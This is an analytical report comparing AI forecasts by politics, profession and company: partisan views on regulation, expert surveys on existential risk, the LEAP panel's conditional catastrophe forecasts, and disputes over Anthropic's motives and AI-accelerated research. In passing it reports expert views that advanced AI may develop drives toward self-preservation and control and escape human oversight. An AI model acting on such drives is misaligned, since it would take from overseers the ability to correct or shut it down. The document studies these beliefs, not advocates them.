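Views on whether government should regulate AI at all fit the hypothesis less well. In 2022, 75% of Democratic officials and 43% of Republican officials said it should. A year later, after ChatGPT's release, the figures were 84% and 68%, so the gap had halved. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports a more recent national poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, in which majorities across party lines said government had not done enough to regulate AI.

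Republicans and Democrats differ more in whom they trust to regulate AI than in how concerned they are about it. In March 2025, Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. These gaps were 18 and 21 points, compared with one point for concern about AI. But trust in a government's ability to regulate partly reflects people's opinion of whoever is running it, and Donald Trump had returned to office two months earlier. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), which reports a February 2026 survey, also found Democrats more doubtful than Republicans that the US government could regulate AI effectively.

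Expectations about AI can also influence which policies people support. Borwein and colleagues found that people who saw AI as a threat favoured policies to delay or prevent job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans, while optimists preferred retraining and help for workers changing careers. But people who already favour regulating business could also come to believe the forecasts that would justify it. A survey taken at a single point in time can't distinguish between these two explanations.

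The evidence supports the hypothesis fairly well for specific policies and the choice of regulator, but less well for whether to regulate at all. Think tanks, parties and unions usually publish a forecast alongside a proposal, and this evidence suggests that the proposal is a better indicator of their politics than the forecast is.

### Experts who disagree about catastrophe

The harms on Bao's list were all far less severe than human extinction, the subject on which prominent AI researchers differ most. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe ranging from 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to less than 1% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun). Field surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students to find out why experts disagree. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements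 from 1 to 5, but did not give probabilities or state their politics. The survey can therefore show which beliefs go with concern about catastrophe, but not whether ideology does.

Field describes two worldviews. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to take catastrophe seriously. Neither worldview is obviously left-wing or right-wing, since a socialist and a libertarian could both think that an off switch will work.

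The experts' answers also differed by job. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But only about ten safety researchers took part, and most of them came from the Cambridge AI safety fellowship where Field did the study, so this gap could easily be a selection effect.

Field suggests that much scepticism about catastrophe comes from not knowing the safety literature. For example, 63% of participants had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People who knew the concept better were less likely to think the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23, or about 5% of the variance). The difference was larger for *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise systems more capable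 than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% thought humans could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Unfamiliarity may be part of the explanation, but the correlation could also arise because people who are afraid of AI read about its dangers. Field's experiment also provides some evidence against ignorance being the main cause. Each participant read one of four short texts, three warning about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article that mentioned no catastrophe. None changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. However, a few minutes' reading is a weak treatment, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

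The experts were also less divided than the two worldviews suggest. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, since a risk can be smaller than its loudest advocates claim and still deserve attention. Reporting only one of them would misrepresent the experts who agreed with both.

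### "Most worries you" and "how probable"

The same problem underlies O'Donovan and colleagues' dispute with AI Impacts, the research group whose extinction question they criticise. In mid-2024 the O'Donovan team, at University College London (UCL), asked researchers what one thing worried them most and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%, which the team presents as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative, long-term dangers.

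The AI Impacts survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had very different results. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to DailyAI, the median answer was at least 5%, and between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the version of the question.

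O'Donovan and colleagues object that this approach treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Others have doubted the answers. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he did not think most respondents were analyzing risk carefully. A researcher who had ignored the survey invitation suggested that people who reply are more likely to be junior or keen to have their voices heard.

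AI Impacts defended its methods in its *FAQ*, which appeared before the UCL paper. Katja Grace, who has led the survey four times, writes there that misunderstandings have caused people to underestimate its robustness, and accepts that a terse description of the 2022 survey may be partly to blame. Grace and colleagues say they took significant steps to reduce and measure bias, including bias in who took part. AI Impacts has also pointed out that it asked about extinction in four different ways and got consistent answers. That is a reasonable reply to the charge that one odd phrasing produced the result, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the survey should not have asked for a probability at all, since all four versions asked for one.

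The UCL number also depends on judgement. O'Donovan and colleagues put "alignment and control", or worries about whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control, in a separate category with 4.0% of answers. An answer could fall into as many as three categories, so between 4.0% and 7.4% mentioned existential risk, alignment and control, or both. Adding the categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment would bring the total to 12% at most, which would overstate existential worry because some of those answers had nothing to do with extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues did not combine these categories, but they did combine four about how people use AI, and reported that they made up nearly 25% of responses. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't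 tell the full story", partly because more people had written about control or alignment.

Even with perfect sorting, the two surveys would measure different things, because how people rank a danger among their worries also depends on how bad it would be and how soon it might come.

Suppose every researcher puts the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of serious harm from misinformation at 90%, and worries about each in proportion to its probability times its badness. Let extinction be $s$ times as bad as the misinformation. Extinction is then the greater worry only if

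$$0.05\,s > 0.9, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s > 18.$$

If everyone thought extinction would be a thousand times as bad as other harms, rather than ten times, the share of people naming it in the UCL survey could rise from 0% to 100% while the AI Impacts median stayed at exactly 5%.

People don't calculate their worries this way. Many would say extinction is incomparably worse than misinformation, but they may still worry more about what they see in the news every day. Most homeowners buy insurance against fire, though few would name it as their greatest worry.

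The two sets of answers are therefore compatible. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey were also very concerned about nearer dangers, and 86% expressed concern about deepfakes, according to DailyAI. People's expectations of the technology also affect what they worry about. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

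Each team's question suits its outlook. AI Impacts studies existential risk, and it asked every respondent for the probability of a catastrophe that many might never have brought up. The UCL team studies how scientists and the public can govern technology together, and it asked each person for one main worry, which will rarely be an unlikely disaster. Neither team had to be dishonest to choose its question this way. But O'Donovan and colleagues also recommend that policymakers work on present risks "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Their 3% can't support that advice, because a policymaker deciding whether to prepare for a catastrophe needs to know how likely it is and how much preparation would help.

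## AI forecasts compared by profession

Forecasting studies rarely ask experts about their politics, but they often record where people work. This lets researchers compare how economists, engineers at AI companies and think-tank researchers answer identical questions. The most thorough comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. The survey found similar forecasts across the professions, but the evidence is not strong enough to prove that a forecaster's institution doesn't matter.

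### How the panel works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel and its first three waves of questions. To find the kind of expert a policymaker would consult, the researchers listed prominent people in four professions. They also invited people from TIME magazine's lists of influential figures in AI and let invitees recommend others.

| Group | Members | Main sources |
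|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | highly cited AI researchers; authors of top-rated conference papers |
| AI industry staff | 76 | contributors to leading models; employees of heavily funded AI companies |
| Economists | 68 | highly cited authors on AI and technology; members of a US panel of prominent economists |
| Policy researchers | 119 | research staff at think tanks and similar organisations |
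| Superforecasters | 60 | a list kept by the forecasting company Good Judgment |
| US public | about 1,400 | mostly diligent participants in the institute's earlier studies |

Each survey has five or six questions, with written rules for deciding the answers later. One asked what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2030. For quantities like this, panellists give a median, a low figure that they think the truth has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. They also explain their reasoning in writing. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys. People can also win prizes for accuracy, under a scoring rule that gives them the best expected score when they report what they really believe.

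To compare the groups, Murphy and colleagues took 14 questions on which one direction clearly meant more AI progress. Counting each date and percentile separately, these gave 68 forecasts. They measured the gap between two groups with a statistic called Cliff's delta:

$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y),$$

where $X$ is the forecast of a randomly chosen member of one group and $Y$ that of a randomly chosen member of the other. It is 0 if neither group tends to give higher forecasts, and 1 if everyone in the first group is above everyone in the second.

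### Similar forecasts from four professions

Four professions make six pairs, so the 68 forecasts produced 408 comparisons. Of these, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Murphy and colleagues conclude that there are no systematic differences between the professions. They say this raises questions about the popular belief that economists doubt AI progress while company employees are optimistic about it.

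Thirty-two is somewhat more than chance would predict, but the comparisons overlap heavily because the same people gave all three percentiles, so the excess may mean little. The small size of the groups is a bigger worry, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge. With 76 industry staff and 68 economists, a single comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least about half a standard deviation, which would explain around 5% of the variance. The effects of politics that Bao found among AI scientists were smaller.

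The large number of comparisons partly makes up for this. If the professions had differed from each other as much as experts differed from the public, roughly a third of the comparisons should have been statistically significant, but only one in thirteen was. Widespread large differences are therefore unlikely, though small ones, or large ones on a few questions, are still possible.

The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts and more in 21%. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. Superforecasters' predictions were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of forecasts, and in the rest they usually expected less progress. For example, they expected driverless cars to provide 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the experts expected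 20%.

That caution had partly faded by Wave 8, which ran in April and May 2026. Panellists forecast when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

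### The gap between the panel and company leaders

Murphy and colleagues found a much wider gap between the median expert and the leaders of AI companies. In public statements, those leaders mostly predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. In Wave 8, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. That wave defined AGI strictly, as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost.

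The median expert also expected US white-collar employment to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, slower than the 6.8% implied by recent trends. But Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

For LEAP, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The institute first reported this widely quoted figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and later corrected the wording. The two differ because someone who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of panellists to call it rapid.

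The comparison is also lopsided, because it sets the median of a large panel against a few famous people who had made bold predictions. Murphy and colleagues accept that the leaders' claims can't be compared directly with LEAP's questions. Some of the panel might well agree with the leaders. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, of which people had solved only one.

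In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd is a LEAP panellist who had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd also reports that AI seems to have solved a problem in September 2026, though formal validation of the result could take several years. The median LEAP expert had expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but the best score was already 94% by September 2026.

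Forecasters in a different survey were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were fairly close on most other benchmarks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. But Todd's ranking matches an earlier result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament in which participants underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it most.

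The gap between the leaders' forecasts and the panel's is therefore poor evidence that money has distorted the leaders' judgement of the technology. They may have known more about what was coming. But anyone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate after 18 months of it. The leaders' better record is also limited to what AI can do. Todd notes that, as most forecasters expected, AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

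### Faster progress or larger effects

People can disagree about AI's effect on the economy because they disagree about how capable AI will become or about what very capable AI would do. To separate these two sources of disagreement, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

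Respondents read three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents gave each scenario a probability and then made a *conditional forecast*, which is a forecast of growth or employment assuming that scenario happens.

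A person's overall forecast should be the average of their conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. For person $i$'s forecast of economic growth $g$, with $s$ standing for the scenario,

$$g_i = \sum_{s} p_i(s)\, g_i(s).$$

An invented example with two scenarios shows why it helps to ask forecasters separately how likely rapid AI progress is and how it would affect economic growth. Ana gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects growth of 3.5% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't, so her overall forecast is 2.3%. Ben agrees with her about the effects but gives rapid progress a 50% chance, so his forecast is 2.75%. Carla agrees with Ana that the chance is 20% but expects growth of 8% if it happens, so her forecast is 3.2%. Carla differs from Ana only about the economic effect of rapid progress, but someone who saw only the overall forecasts might think she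 was the most confident of the three that AI would progress rapidly.

Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about the effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would come. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, so few of them can have been assuming that AI would stall. Yet the median forecast for annual US growth was 2.5% in every group, only a little above the 2.0% that official and private forecasters typically expect over the medium run.

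In the rapid scenario, economists forecast growth of 3.5%, and the experts as a whole forecast about 4%. Economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. The experts attributed about half of that fall to AI, or around 10 million lost jobs. That is about a tenth of the number in the Sanders report, even though the forecast covers a longer period and assumes extremely capable AI. However, the Senate staff counted jobs that AI could replace.

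Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it, and that regulation, social norms or practical problems could delay its use. Economists' disagreement about effects could therefore include disagreement about whether governments would hold AI back or companies would rush to replace staff. A person's politics or worldview could easily affect their views on these questions, which a better AI benchmark would do little to settle.

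The groups differed much more over policy than over growth. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers, 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% supported a job guarantee. The public supported all three. Similarly, local officials from different parties disagreed more about what to do about AI than about its effects.

### Conditional forecasts of catastrophe

LEAP used the same method for catastrophic risk in Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, a much lower threshold than extinction. The table gives the median expert's probability that AI causes such a catastrophe.

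| AI catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Forecasters can disagree about the risk of catastrophe because they disagree about the speed of AI progress, even if they agree on how dangerous AI would be at each speed. Suppose two people accept the median expert's figures for 2100, leaving out the moderate scenario for simplicity. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it a 60% chance, their overall risk estimates are 2.8% and 6.8%.

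Expectations about the speed of AI progress don't fully explain the difference in forecasts, however. Someone who was certain of rapid progress but shared the median expert's view of the danger would put the risk at only 10% by 2100, or 5% by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives an expert median of 2% by 2050 when no scenario is specified, while Amodei estimates a 25% chance of disaster within a few decades. The two estimates may not refer to quite the same event, but if they are even roughly comparable, Amodei must also think that powerful AI is several times more dangerous than the median expert does.

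In their written reasons, optimistic and pessimistic experts alike said that faster progress would raise the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. The second disagreement seems to be about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some experts expected smaller accidents to prompt governments to act first. People's trust in governments to respond could depend on their politics, although LEAP's results don't show whether it does.

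Conditional forecasts do not show that faster progress would itself cause the whole increase from 2% to 10%, since a world with rapid progress might also have weaker regulation or a more intense arms race. A panellist who thinks rapid progress is nearly impossible may not have thought hard about its consequences.

The public thought serious but smaller harm was less likely than the experts did. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public said 35%. Yet in Wave 8, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. Superforecasters therefore gave the highest probability of serious harm and were also the most likely to expect a positive overall effect. These views are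 consistent, but a campaigner on either side could quote only the one that supports their case.

Wave 10 makes selective quotation even easier because it also included questions about benefits under the same scenarios. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if progress was rapid and 85 if it was slow. A company could truthfully report that experts expect rapid progress to add ten years to life expectancy, and a group that wants to slow AI down could just as truthfully report that they expect it to make a global catastrophe five times as likely.

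### Does it matter where a forecaster works?

The similarity between professions could partly result from who agreed to take part. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to *effective altruism*, compared with 14% of the people invited. This movement tries to find the most effective ways to improve the world and has made AI risk one of its main causes. Staff of leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to effective altruism, helped fund both LEAP and the survey by Karger and colleagues, which may have made some people more willing to take part and others less willing.

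Murphy and colleagues corrected for the imbalance by giving more weight to lab staff and less to people with ties to effective altruism, and their main results barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but weighting only makes the lab employees who took part count for more. If those who declined had more extreme views or were more loyal to their employers, weighting could not make up for their missing answers.

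The professions are also broad categories. Only 20 of the 76 industry staff worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so comparing "industry" with "economists" is weak evidence about the companies with most at stake. The policy group included people from the AI Now Institute, which is highly critical of big technology companies; the Abundance Institute, which is enthusiastic about new technology; and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI. If their staff gave very different forecasts, the differences would mostly cancel out in the group's median. Comparing organisations would be a much better test, but LEAP probably has too few people from each.

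Medians can conceal differences between professions too. If every economist gives 5% and the industry staff are evenly split between 1% and 9%, both groups have a median of 5%, and Cliff's delta is zero. But the industry group would contain people who wanted to shut AI development down and people who wanted to speed it up. Both studies do show that members of the same profession disagree a lot. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between individuals, and the rest to each person's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues likewise found that differences between groups were small compared with differences within them, so knowing that someone is an economist is little help in guessing their forecast.

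Another limitation is that LEAP measures what people think when their employer isn't involved. Murphy and colleagues quote panellists' reasoning without naming them, and the prizes reward accuracy. This encourages honest answers, but it removes the pressures that might slant an institution's published forecast. An economist at a trade union and one at a business lobby could give LEAP the same number and then write reports with opposite messages for their employers. LEAP's findings make it less likely that such reports differ because the two professions expect different futures, but institutions could still slant their forecasts to suit their own interests.

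Even LEAP's own summaries have caused a similar dispute. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, by Good Judgment, the company that supplied the superforecasters, criticizes the institute's blog post on Wave 5, which covered when AI would beat a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment objects to the word "bullish" and says the full report gives a very different account. The company has an interest here, since it argues that the best forecasts come from superforecasters working with AI, and would not want readers to think that AI could soon replace superforecasters.

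Neither study tested whether left-wing and right-wing experts forecast differently. Murphy and colleagues used party identification to weight the public sample, but their only measure of ideology among experts was whether they had ties to effective altruism. They defined those ties so loosely that anyone working on AI safety counted, so the measure reflects a person's field as much as their beliefs. None of the 14 questions they used to compare the professions concerned catastrophe, the topic on which people with those ties seem most likely to differ from other experts.

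LEAP could fill this gap by asking its experts one question about their politics. Bao's figures imply that politics explains roughly 2.5% of the variance in the harms that AI scientists expect. If it explained as much of the variance in LEAP's forecasts, a panel of 339 would have about an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

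## Forecasts and risk assessments by AI companies

LEAP quotes its panellists anonymously, but an AI company publishes forecasts under its own name. Investors, customers and regulators read these forecasts, and their beliefs affect the company's income. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic's founders built the company around a fear that AI could end humanity, and that it is now a public company worth $1 trillion.

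### What a company could gain

A forecast that AI will soon do most office work suggests enormous future revenue, which attracts investors. A warning that AI could cause a disaster may lead to rules that a rich company can afford to follow but a newcomer can't. Reassurance about safety or jobs keeps customers buying and eases politicians' concerns.

People in the industry disagree about which of these effects matters most. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser, says Anthropic uses warnings to win rules that suit it. But Kahn (2026) reports, in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, that the investor Gavin Baker complained on a podcast Sacks co-hosts that warnings by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, turn the public against AI and make business harder. Both could be right, since warnings might give Anthropic a larger share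 of a smaller market. But anyone who attributes the company's forecasts to self-interest should say which effect is stronger before seeing the forecast.

Bayesian updating shows why. Suppose an observer gives a 50% chance that interest shapes a company's forecasts. An honest company would issue a warning half the time, and so would a self-interested one, because warnings and reassurance can both pay. Then

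$$P(\text{interest} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 50\%,$$

so the observer has learned nothing from the warning. Now suppose the observer commits in advance to a more precise claim, that a self-interested company about to sell shares would issue a warning only 10% of the time. A warning would then lower the probability of interest to 17%, and reassurance would raise it to 64%.

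### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, Sacks replied to a post by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). *Regulatory capture* usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it is supposed to control, but Sacks uses it for a company that frightens the government into passing rules that only that company can easily follow. This accusation is specific enough to test. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry.

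Amodei wrote in August 2026 that many of the rules Anthropic had favoured exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to cutting-edge models. That counts against the simplest version of the charge that Anthropic supports regulation to shut out small rivals, because a company with that aim should support rules that burden them most.

But the threat to Anthropic's sales may come from rivals other than small start-ups. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI that beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in blind tests of front-end coding, at roughly 40% lower cost. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, which would let anyone run it on their own computers. A rule limited to the most capable models would exempt a start-up but could still restrict a competitor like this one.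 Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for such models while addressing their particular risks. Sacks replies that any agency for testing AI would create queues for approval and handicap the United States against China.

In March 2026, Sacks conceded that Anthropic might have acted for ideological reasons rather than to keep competitors out, according to the conservative outlet MRC Free Speech America (2026). Amodei also blames ideology, but on the other side of the dispute. He wrote that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to think all regulation slows technology and ends in regulatory capture, while people outside that circle see regulation as a check on corporate power, and that both views are too simple.

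Anthropic's accusers also have interests. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) notes that Sacks and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology circles, and that Anthropic spends billions developing a technology it says it fears. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judges that Clark and Amodei are sincere and that the charge is convenient for some of Anthropic's competitors. Even if they are sincere, Clark and Amodei could still reason towards conclusions that suit them.

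A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its predictions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers an exchange about this between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner. Amodei's examples of sacrifices by Anthropic included backing California's law on frontier AI, blocking many biology-related uses of its models, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's complaints included $500 billion of deals for computing power and Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control.

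Calvin also objected to Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which would have overridden significant parts of state law. The bill is hard to reconcile with Sacks's accusation that the company had caused a "frenzy" of state regulation. A critic could find an ulterior motive for every item on Amodei's own list, as he admitted, so such lists rarely change anyone's mind.

### Amodei's job forecast

In May 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that the company did not yet see a significant impact on the US labour market. In *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, Lichtenberg (2026) treats McCrory's essay as a rebuttal of Amodei's forecast.

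McCrory noted that unemployment stood at 4.2% in June 2026, a level the Federal Reserve associates with full employment. He also found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to automate than among workers whose jobs contain few. This comparison is more informative than the overall rate, because a strong economy could hide job losses caused by AI. McCrory's explanation is that AI is very good at some tasks and poor at others. No occupation in the Labor Department's database has all its tasks handled by Claude, so people still have to direct the work and catch mistakes.

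None of this refutes Amodei's forecast, because the period it covers runs from May 2026 to May 2030 and was only two months old when McCrory wrote. Suppose someone gave the unemployment spike a 60% chance, spread evenly over those 48 months. Two months without a spike should lower that to

$$\frac{0.6 - 0.6 \times \frac{2}{48}}{1 - 0.6 \times \frac{2}{48}} = \frac{0.575}{0.975} \approx 59\%.$$

This assumes that the spike would come without warning. If job losses would build up gradually, McCrory's data are stronger evidence against Amodei's forecast. Suppose there was a 50% chance that early signs would already be visible if Amodei was right, and a 5% chance if he was wrong. Finding no signs would then reduce the probability that he was right from 60% to 44%. Lichtenberg similarly argues that the pace of change Amodei described should already have caused the two groups' unemployment rates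 to diverge.

McCrory does not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by July 2027. He and Amodei could both be right if the job losses come in 2028 or later.

A bigger problem with Amodei's forecast is that he said unemployment "could" spike but gave no probability. If unemployment is 5% in 2030, he can still say that a spike had been possible. His later statements also differ on how AI will affect jobs. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would expand the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he said that lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology.

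Amodei and McCrory work for the same company, so its interests alone can't explain why they sound so different. It is a weak explanation to say that Amodei was impressing investors while McCrory was calming politicians, because it would fit equally well if they had swapped roles. To Anthropic's credit, its chief economist publicly reported a finding that made its chief executive look wrong, whereas former OpenAI staff have accused that company of discouraging unwelcome economic research. However, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has held back other findings.

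### AI that speeds up AI research

In autumn 2026, three leading companies described how much AI was accelerating their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set publicly a year earlier, and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Mowshowitz lists this figure among Calvin's complaints. Google DeepMind, however, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

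The companies measured different things. The table also includes a staffing study by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, and OpenAI's November follow-up.

| Company | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI agents' working time compared with researchers', mid-August | 3.1 to 1 |
| OpenAI | Two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed unaided, October | 46% |
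| Anthropic | Interactive AI agents' hours compared with employees', August | 6 to 1 |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude led, August | 26% |
| Google DeepMind | Growth of its internal index of AI capability | steady |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that still needed human steering or contributions | about 88% |

The two ratios of working time aren't comparable, because OpenAI's covers its research organisation, while Anthropic's covers employees generally and counts only the agents that people work with interactively. Working time is also a poor measure of results, because an agent that runs all night and fails adds as many hours as one that succeeds. Anthropic's 26% figure relies on its own models' ratings of who led each piece of work. Google DeepMind's index comes closest to measuring progress itself, but it could miss a recent acceleration.

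Even a huge speed-up in one part of research may have little effect on the whole. If AI makes a fraction $f$ of the work $k$ times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}.$$

If coding takes up 40% of research time and AI makes it ten times faster, research as a whole becomes only 1.56 times faster. OpenAI gave the same warning about its own numbers, saying that the least automatable tasks would become the bottleneck, that computing power also limits progress, and that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measures. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Three labs with similar technology could therefore have published all the figures in the table honestly.

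Different measures probably don't fully explain the difference between the labs' accounts. OpenAI said its findings matched a widespread impression among staff that AI was meaningfully speeding up research. That is hard to reconcile with "no significant speed-up" unless the labs really differ. Google DeepMind's message also changed. In an interview that The News International reported in late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

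Commercial interest explains little of this, because Google also competes for customers and researchers and had good reasons to claim a lead. One could argue after the fact that its large advertising business gave it less need to impress anyone than OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on investors' faith in AI. OpenAI combined excitement with alarm. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that on the weekend OpenAI announced its research intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

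An outside assessment did not settle the question either. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually extensive access to Anthropic's data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. But readers would not have had a clear answer even with better access, because METR reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. The problem may be getting worse, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

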